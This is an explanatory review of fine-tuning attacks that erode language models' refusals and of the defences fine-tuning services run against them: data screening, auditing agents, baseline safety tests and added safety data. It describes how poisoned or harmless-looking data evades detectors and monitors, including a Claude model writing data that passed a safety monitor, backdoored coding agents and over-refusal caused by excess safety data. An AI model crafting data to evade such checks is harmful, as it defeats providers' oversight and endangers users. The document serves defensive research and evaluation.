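| Content filter | Harm is visible in a single example | Yes, in many experiments | Often a smaller loss of refusal, sometimes a less useful model |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Bad examples are a minority and stand apart in the model's representations | Yes, shown for image classifiers | For a poisoner, a weaker attack and a limit on the amount of poison; for a customer who controls all the data, possibly nothing |
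| Comparison with known refusals | Damaging examples resemble harmful answers more than refusals | Plausible | Knowledge of the model or a similar one, and probably a weaker effect |
| Influence functions, gradient attribution | A score from one set of weights predicts an example's effect over the whole training run | Plausible | Knowledge of the model, more computation, and probably a weaker effect |
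| Safety test of the trained model | The test requests resemble the attacker's requests | Yes, if the loss is conditional | The loss of refusal is no longer general |

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on spectral signatures and activation clustering. It showed that a poisoner can suppress the separation between poisoned and clean images. Spectral signatures caught 98% of the poison in a standard attack but only 10% to 13% in two adaptive ones. SPECTRE, their stronger successor, caught at least 96% in each of six standard attacks but no more than 7% in the adaptive ones.

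Evading detection made one adaptive attack less effective. It succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the standard attack it was based on. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when the amount of poison grew too large. Even when they were hardest to detect, they left some difference between poisoned and clean images, though finding it required knowing which images were poisoned. All these experiments planted backdoors in image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal.

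Gradient scores should be harder to evade because they estimate the damage directly. However, they are usually computed from one set of weights, and training changes the weights. If weight updates can turn toward the directions that refusal depends on, as Springer and colleagues propose, some data could score as harmless at the start and still do harm later. This may be possible, since the rewritten requests of Wang, Hu and colleagues caused weight changes that barely resembled those from openly harmful training. A provider could reduce the risk by recomputing the scores partway through training.

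### The limit of pointwise screening

A more basic weakness of pointwise screening is that it judges each training example and each output on its own. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that such screening can't fully prevent misuse. If the provider would want to accept every example individually, the whole dataset passes, whatever effect the examples have in combination.

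This part of the argument rests on logic, but only experiments can show that a dataset of acceptable examples can make a model give forbidden help. Davies and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenAI's service with multiple-choice questions, and they leave longer answers to future work. Their result also depends on assumptions about what customers may submit and how much a model's harmless answers vary, which they consider realistic. They tested answers to particular questions and didn't measure whether the model refuses less in general. The limit applies only to filters that keep no record of earlier examples, so a provider can respond by examining many examples together.

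That response doesn't always work. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of poisoned data survived 11 data-level defenses, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and a filter that had a full description of the attack. The poisoned data gave models a favorable attitude toward a chosen person, country or religion. After filtering with spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favorite 36% to 78% of the time, depending on the target. Randomly removing a tenth of the data gave the same range.

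The failure of the outlier methods is not very surprising, because nearly all the datasets in the main tests consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which left no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The researchers also computed the representations with a separate, general-purpose text model instead of the model they were fine-tuning. The failure of the fully informed filter is more worrying. It had neither handicap, yet it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. In another test, though, an informed filter caught every poisoned example in reconstructions of the attacks by Davies and colleagues and flagged no clean ones. How much it helps to know the attack therefore depends on whether the individual examples contain anything to recognize.

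An attacker can also automate the search for data that passes a filter. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned. They call the test deliberately one-sided because Claude could practice against the monitor, which resembled one of several defenses that Anthropic uses. The result is a strong reason not to publish a filter or allow unlimited tries against it, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who has neither advantage.

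### Advantages of the service

A fine-tuning provider acts after the attacker has submitted the data, so it can choose a detector the attacker didn't expect, repeat the check when a better detector appears, and withdraw a model that fails. An attacker who prepared for one published method may fail against another, although the attacks of Qi, Xie and colleagues evaded several related methods at once.

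The provider can also keep its reference examples secret. Gradient scores depend heavily on these examples, as He and colleagues found when they switched to hate speech, so data that scores well against a public reference set might score badly against a private one. This is plausible but unproven, and an attacker might guess a similar reference set. Hiding the weights also gives only partial protection, because examples chosen with one open model damaged other models.

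Limiting repeated tries has a more predictable benefit. Suppose a detector catches 56% of malicious datasets and each try is independent. An attacker with one try gets through 44% of the time, while one with five tries gets at least one dataset through about 94% of the time. Closing an account after the first clear detection would help, as long as opening a new one is difficult. Giving little detail about why a dataset failed would also help, because attackers would learn less from each try, but it would frustrate honest customers.

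The provider's largest advantage is that it can examine the whole dataset and the trained model together. Egler and colleagues tested this with an auditing agent, a language model that can read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. They tested the agent on five harmless fine-tuning jobs and eight attacks from the literature, whose data passed ordinary content moderation. The agent audited each job 20 times and gave it a risk score. The table shows the share of audits that identified an attack when the score threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms.

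| What the auditing agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models and a safety test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All of these, a summary of the whole dataset and a tool for running code | 56.2% |

The best combinations worked because the agent could find a suspicious pattern in the data and then test whether the model responded to it. The dataset summary helped the agent find attacks in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so a current model would probably do better.

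However, giving the agent more tools didn't always help. When it could read the training data and question both models, it detected 20.3% of attacks, slightly fewer than with the training data alone. Adding the dataset summary to the tools with which it had detected 47.7% reduced the rate to 4.2%. With 5% false alarms allowed, the agent detected 59.5% using the same tools, so the result depends heavily on a few audits of harmless jobs.

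These detection rates are still too low to rely on alone. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, the agent would catch about 6 of the 10 attacks in 10,000 jobs and raise about 100 false alarms. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

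Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The agent gave high risk scores to some harmless jobs whose models had become less safe, as can happen after training on Alpaca. Such a score is a mistake if the provider is trying to identify attackers, but useful if it is deciding whether to release the model.

Other methods also go beyond checking single examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts misalignment from a sample of the dataset and a report on it, then uses the forecast to flag individual examples. A provider that holds the weights can also compare the model's activations before and after training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that these differences can reveal the subject of a narrow dataset. This could help a provider spot an effect the customer didn't declare,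 but the differences may be harder to interpret after training on more varied data.

In *Phantom Transfer*, testing the trained model also exposed some of the data that had passed every filter. When models trained on the plain version of the attack were questioned directly, a judge became suspicious in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the attitude appeared only after a trigger. A general loss of refusal is closer to the plain version, because the provider already knows which behavior to test.

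### What changes when the weights are public

The developer loses all these advantages when a dishonest user downloads an open-weight model and trains it privately. The developer can't inspect the user's data, use a secret reference set, limit the number of tries, test the result or withdraw the model. The user also doesn't need benign-looking data, because openly harmful examples usually remove refusal more effectively and no filter blocks them.

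An honest user who fine-tunes an open-weight model on other people's data is in a better position, because they can still examine the whole dataset, keep a reference set private and test the finished model. The poisoner usually can't see the results, so they can't easily refine the attack. But they can study the same starting weights in advance, which isn't possible when a service keeps the weights hidden.

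### Which claims are proved

Two of the limits are mathematical results. No detector works against every possible attack, and no test of a model's answers before fine-tuning can guarantee its behavior afterward. Neither result rules out detecting a general loss of refusal in the fine-tuned model.

In experiments, attackers have evaded some defenses, including outlier detection in image classifiers, pointwise screening on a commercial service and a range of filters for language-model data. Neither the adaptive attacks on outlier detection nor the *Phantom Transfer* data was designed to make models stop refusing harmful requests in general. In the auditing experiments, detection rates were highest when audits combined the training data with tests of the model, but some combinations did worse than the training data alone.

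An attacker might be able to design harmless-looking data that weakens refusal and also evades gradient scores or comparisons with known refusals. Providers might make this too difficult in practice by keeping reference sets secret and limiting repeated attempts. Both claims are only plausible so far, and testing either would require an attacker who optimizes against these detectors and a provider that measures how much the data still weakens refusal.

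## Fine-tuning services in practice and what the evidence implies for them

A company that sells fine-tuning can see both the customer's data and the finished model, so it is well placed to notice if the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their checks in some detail, while public descriptions of Amazon's and Google's checks are more general.

### What the services check

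Before training, OpenAI's moderation system checks the training file and can reject it if too many examples violate the company's usage policies or are meant to make the model produce such content. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, illicit advice and sensitive data, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many responses in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. It also advises customers to test the model for their own uses.

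Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Its 2025 *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar procedure for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often the responses are harmful in the same four categories. It then marks the model "deployable or not deployable" and stores only that result. Customers can't adjust the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check.

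These checks leave some gaps. Microsoft's four categories don't include fraud or malware, yet Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that requests of both kinds were among the most likely to succeed after fine-tuning. OpenAI's list includes illicit advice. Both companies also test the fine-tuned model against a fixed threshold instead of comparing it with the model the customer started from. If the threshold were 10%, a model could go from answering 1% of harmful requests to answering 9% and still pass. Neither company describes a safety check during the training run.

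Both companies tell the customer which categories failed and let them revise the data and try again. This helps honest customers, but it also gives an attacker feedback on each attempt, and Microsoft doesn't charge for failed attempts.

Amazon offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that customers are responsible for their inputs and the model's outputs, and that Amazon may use automated detection to find violations of its own terms or the model developer's. AWS also offers content safeguards that customers can configure, and it promises never to share inputs and outputs with model developers. Anthropic therefore has to rely on Amazon or the customer to notice if a customer's version of Claude stops refusing.

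In a late-2025 comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute reported that Amazon's and Google's fine-tuning services both had safety mitigations, but it did not describe them. Customers could fine-tune only an older, smaller Claude model on Amazon's Bedrock, while Google's Vertex AI offered several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro, which the institute listed as Google's frontier model. Offering only weaker models limits the harm if fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, because a weaker model is less able to help with dangerous tasks.

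Some services also fine-tune open-weight models. Microsoft fine-tunes models such as Ministral-3B, which one real-estate company used to build a home search. Microsoft's published description of its data and model checks names only OpenAI's models. The Future of Life Institute found no safeguards designed to resist tampering, such as retraining, in the open-weight models released by Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. A service that fine-tunes these models could still run every check that OpenAI runs, but if it gives the customer the finished weights, it can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. A customer who fails the checks can also train the same model elsewhere.

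### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer start new jobs. The remaining active customers will lose that ability on January 6, 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the shutdown date is January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models just before the fine-tuning deadline will be able to use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

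OpenAI's published timeline for the shutdown gives no reason, but its email to developers does. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company as writing that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer speculated that the company was short of computing power.

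Customers can still fine-tune commercial models elsewhere. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google and Amazon still offered it. Microsoft plans to let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 until it retires the base model, and to keep the fine-tuned models available for another year. Some of OpenAI's customers may therefore move to Microsoft and fine-tune the same models under Microsoft's checks.

### Harmless jobs that fail and attacks that pass

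Several developers have complained on OpenAI's forum that the company's checks stopped harmless fine-tuning jobs. These reports are anecdotal. Other people can't inspect the data, and developers whose jobs pass have little reason to post.

In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and several other models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file, even at a very strict setting. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another developer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. One model passed the safety check, but a new one trained on the same data with the same settings failed. A reply announced that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, so the check was probably at fault. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, jobs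 stopped because the safety evaluation reported an error, not because it wrongly judged a model unsafe, but either problem delays customers.

Egler and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that moderation flags the wrong examples. They hid 10 attack examples among 990 ordinary ones from HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpful answers. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a mild reflection on death, but none of the attack examples. Egler and colleagues trained all their attacked models through OpenAI's own service, so all eight attacks got past the checks OpenAI had in place in 2025.

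### What the auditing agent adds

Egler and colleagues' auditing agent is the closest published test of what a service could do with full access. When a risk score of 9 or more out of 10 counted as an alarm, the agent detected at most 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In one test, the agent worked out a substitution cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. The agent did worst on subliminal learning, where the data were number lists written by a misaligned model. When it detected that attack, it often did so because it mistook a phrase such as "just the numbers" for a way of getting around refusals.

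Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An audit in which an agent read the data and questioned both models took about 24 steps and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. When Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten such audits and investigate further, the detection rate at zero false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Ten audits would cost about $10, or 8% of the average job's price, plus the cost of the review. A small customer's job may cost much less than $120, so auditing would be a larger share of its price.

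The agent is less useful for detecting the subtle loss of refusal that harmless data can cause. Egler and colleagues counted every alarm on an ordinary dataset as false, so their results don't show how often the agent finds accidental damage. They say such cases remain a challenge. Some of the high scores had little to do with refusal. The agent rated a dataset about proteins and disease as risky because it thought the data contained false medical information. A model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, but not very coherently.

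A service could avoid some of this confusion by having the agent give two scores, one for signs of a deliberate attack and one for any change in safety. A high score for change in safety would justify holding the model back without accusing the customer of anything.

### How many alarms would be right

Attacks are probably rare among real jobs, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 jobs are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless jobs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share *π* of jobs is bad, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of correct alarms is

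$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The number of jobs is realistic for a large service. OpenAI reported in 2024 that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models since it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. The share of attacks is invented because no provider has published the real figure.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, or one harmless job in 1,050. To be 95% confident that a detector is this accurate, a service would need to run it on more than 3,000 harmless jobs without a single false alarm. Egler and colleagues based their reported false-alarm rate on 100 audits.

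A second check on the flagged jobs would reduce false alarms. If it catches 80% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless jobs, 76 correct alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so about 43% are correct. The two checks together miss 24 of the 100 attacks. This calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both might wrongly flag the same harmless medical dataset.

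The result also depends on what the service is looking for. Suppose it is looking for models that have lost refusal for any reason, and 10% of jobs produce such a model. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the first example, the service would get 9,500 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones, so 84% of its alarms would be correct. A check is therefore much more reliable for deciding whether a model is safe to release than for deciding whether a customer is dishonest.

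### Test every model against its own baseline

The most useful step is to send the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning. Comparing the responses directly measures any loss of safety behavior, whatever caused it. Inspecting the fine-tuning data or relying on the original model's safety score is not a reliable substitute.

Microsoft lets customers run ready-made safety tests on a fine-tuned model and its base model and compare the results side by side. It calls evaluation especially important for fine-tuned models, but customers have to choose to run the comparison. A service could run it automatically and consider the result when deciding whether to release the model.

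The test should cover more than English questions in a standard format. The requests should include the languages in the training data, because Hawkins and colleagues found that a safety loss can appear in one language and not another. Some should also use the customer's system prompt and imitate the form of the training examples, since several of the attacks Egler and colleagues studied could be detected only with such requests. The service should use the same prompts for both models, because a different system prompt can change the results without any training. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise the service might approve a model that refuses everything.

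Small tests can miss a serious loss of safety in one category. A set of 330 requests in 11 categories has only 30 in each. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests about fraud, it has about a 41% chance of answering two or fewer of the 30. A service that sets separate thresholds for each category, as OpenAI does, needs many more requests to apply them reliably. Repeating the test also helps, because chat models don't always give the same response.

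For most customers, this would mean a short delay. For some, the service would hold back a model that does its job well, and a few of those decisions would be wrong. Wrong decisions are especially likely for customers who train models to answer with a single letter or label, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a safety classifier marked many such meaningless answers as unsafe. Human review of disputed results would reduce these errors. When a model has in fact lost safety behavior, the service could offer a short round of training on refusals, which restored refusal in some experiments, and then retest it on both harmful and harmless requests.

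### Add safety data by default

A service can also try to prevent the loss of safety behavior by mixing safety examples into the customer's data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by adding between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. They trained three models with 7 to 13 billion weights on these mixtures. Safety began to improve with 100 added examples, and the models were much less harmful with 500 to 1,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the mixture. The paper's summary gives the useful amount as about 3%.

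The models kept their general abilities. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the version without safety data won 30.2% of the time and the version with 2,000 safety examples won 33.0%. They scored 77.2% and 77.1%, respectively, on a test of yes-or-no questions.

But too much safety data made the models refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with safe questions that contained alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about where to shoot a photo. When the fine-tuning data included 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the total, the model responded to more than half of the 50 questions as if they were dangerous. This problem didn't show up in general benchmarks, so a service that relied on them would miss the main drawback for honest customers.

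The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied more often when the test used commands, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." Training on commands, or on an even mix of the two, worked better. Safety data in a standard format might likewise protect less well when a customer's users write in another language or style, although the study didn't test that.

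The LLaMA and Falcon models in these experiments had no earlier safety training, so the results show that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse while it learns to follow instructions. They don't show that such examples keep a safety-trained chat model safe. Later experiments come closer to testing that. In the 2026 tests of GradShield, adding safety examples prevented most of the damage when the harmful part of the data looked harmless, but very little when it was openly harmful. A few safety examples also reduced the damage from Guan and colleagues' outliers. Safety data is therefore a reasonable default against accidents, but a service can't rely on it to stop an attacker.

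A service could limit unnecessary refusals by training on harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. The experiments on selective refusal in Arabic support this approach. However, some of these examples would train the model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused, and Wang, Hu and colleagues weakened refusal by doing that. The right mixture probably differs between models, so the service should test each base model to choose it.

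OpenAI leaves it to customers to add safety data. When a fine-tuned model fails its safety checks, the company suggests consulting its Model Spec for ideas about additional training data. Including safety data by default would help customers who don't know that harmless data can weaken a model's safety behavior. Customers with unusual needs, such as training a classifier to recognize threats, should be able to request a different mixture as long as the finished model passes its tests.

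### Screen whole datasets

Screening the dataset before training can catch attacks that a general safety test would miss, because the data may contain clues about how to trigger the harmful behavior. The service should screen all of the data, because the auditing agent often missed the attack in which only 1% of examples were harmful, unless a cheaper model had first read the whole dataset and flagged suspicious parts.

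Pattern detectors and gradient scores could add to this, but neither is ready to be the sole basis for a decision. Gradient filtering helped most in tests with planted examples, and on ordinary data it can discard more data than a small customer can spare. A service could instead use the scores to decide which datasets to audit and which examples the auditor should read first.

For honest customers, the main drawback of having their training data inspected is the loss of privacy, since the data may include medical notes, legal documents or conversations with their own customers. Microsoft limits the intrusion by running its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and keeping only the final verdict. But a service that doesn't keep the data can't scan it again when a better detector appears, or notice that several accounts have submitted parts of the same attack. Storing a short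 audit report, with the customer's knowledge, would be a compromise, though it would help less than storing the data.

False alarms also do more harm at this stage because the customer hasn't yet received a model. Since most alarms about attackers are likely to be false, a flagged dataset should normally lead to a closer audit or a stricter test of the finished model. Outright rejection makes sense when the data is openly harmful or when an auditor has shown that the model responds to a hidden instruction.

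### Monitor what the model writes

Some harmful behavior will appear only after release, for example when a user's prompt includes a trigger that nobody tested. Amazon's abuse detection can look for harmful use then, and Microsoft builds content filters and abuse detection into its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft also applies the same rules on prohibited uses to fine-tuned models as to the originals.

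The evidence for monitoring outputs is mostly indirect. When harmless data makes a model stop refusing harmful requests in general, its answers are often openly harmful. The safety classifiers that Guan and colleagues tested were good at recognizing such text in training data, so a filter on the model's answers might do about as well, although it would have to handle a much wider range of conversations. The filter would be less useful against answers in a cipher or a model that has become dishonest. Checking outputs one at a time also can't stop an attacker who spreads the harm over many harmless-looking answers. Comparing an account's outputs over time would help with some of these cases.

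Monitoring can interfere with legitimate work. For example, a standard filter may block violent text that a crime fiction publisher or a team moderating online abuse needs a model to handle. AWS addresses this by letting customers configure their safeguards, but dishonest customers would also want to loosen them. A service could allow looser settings for a stated purpose while keeping its own abuse detection running. Amazon's policy is to store or review inputs and outputs only in limited circumstances, which protects privacy but leaves less material for reconstructing an attack later.

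### Verify customers for strong models

Identity checks have the weakest direct evidence of these measures, because none of the experiments tested whether they reduce attacks. The argument for them is that other defenses work better when an attacker can't open a new account after each failure.

The benefit of verification depends on how much stronger the service's model is than models anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai had fully released the weights of their frontier models by late 2025. Someone who can get the help they want from such a model has no reason to deceive a fine-tuning service. Verification is most worthwhile for models that are far more capable than open-weight models in areas such as hacking or biology.

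Requiring verification would also exclude some honest people. Students, independent researchers and small companies may have trouble producing business records, and others may have good reasons not to hand over identity documents. A service could let anyone fine-tune its weaker models and require verification only for the strongest ones. Anthropic's decision to offer fine-tuning on Bedrock only for an older, smaller Claude model had part of the same effect without identity checks, though it also kept honest customers from fine-tuning better models.

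### When the problem is someone else's dataset

A customer who unknowingly uses a poisoned dataset is a victim. The service should tell them which examples look suspicious and where those examples came from, rather than give the vague error messages that make sense for an attacker. Verifying customers' identities does little good here, because a well-known company can download a bad dataset as easily as anyone else. Checking the data's origin is more useful. A service could audit popular public datasets once, then confirm that a customer's copy matches the audited version.

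The harm may also be unrelated to refusal. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets can make coding agents run malicious code on a user's computer. A model could do this while refusing every harmful request in an ordinary safety test, and extra refusal examples wouldn't address it. A coding agent's baseline test should therefore include ordinary programming tasks in a sealed environment, with a record of the commands the agent runs and the outside systems it tries to contact.

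Minnich and colleagues give the same warning about poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that someone else has already trained. These are a particular problem for services that fine-tune open-weight models, because a customer may start from a poisoned checkpoint. A comparison before and after fine-tuning could then show no change even though the model is dangerous in both tests. The service should instead compare the finished model with the original developer's release.

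Outlier detectors are more likely to work when an honest customer's data has been poisoned than when the customer is dishonest, because the poison is probably a small part of the data. But Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, so a customer who combines several sources still needs a test of the model trained on the combination, even if each dataset has been audited separately.
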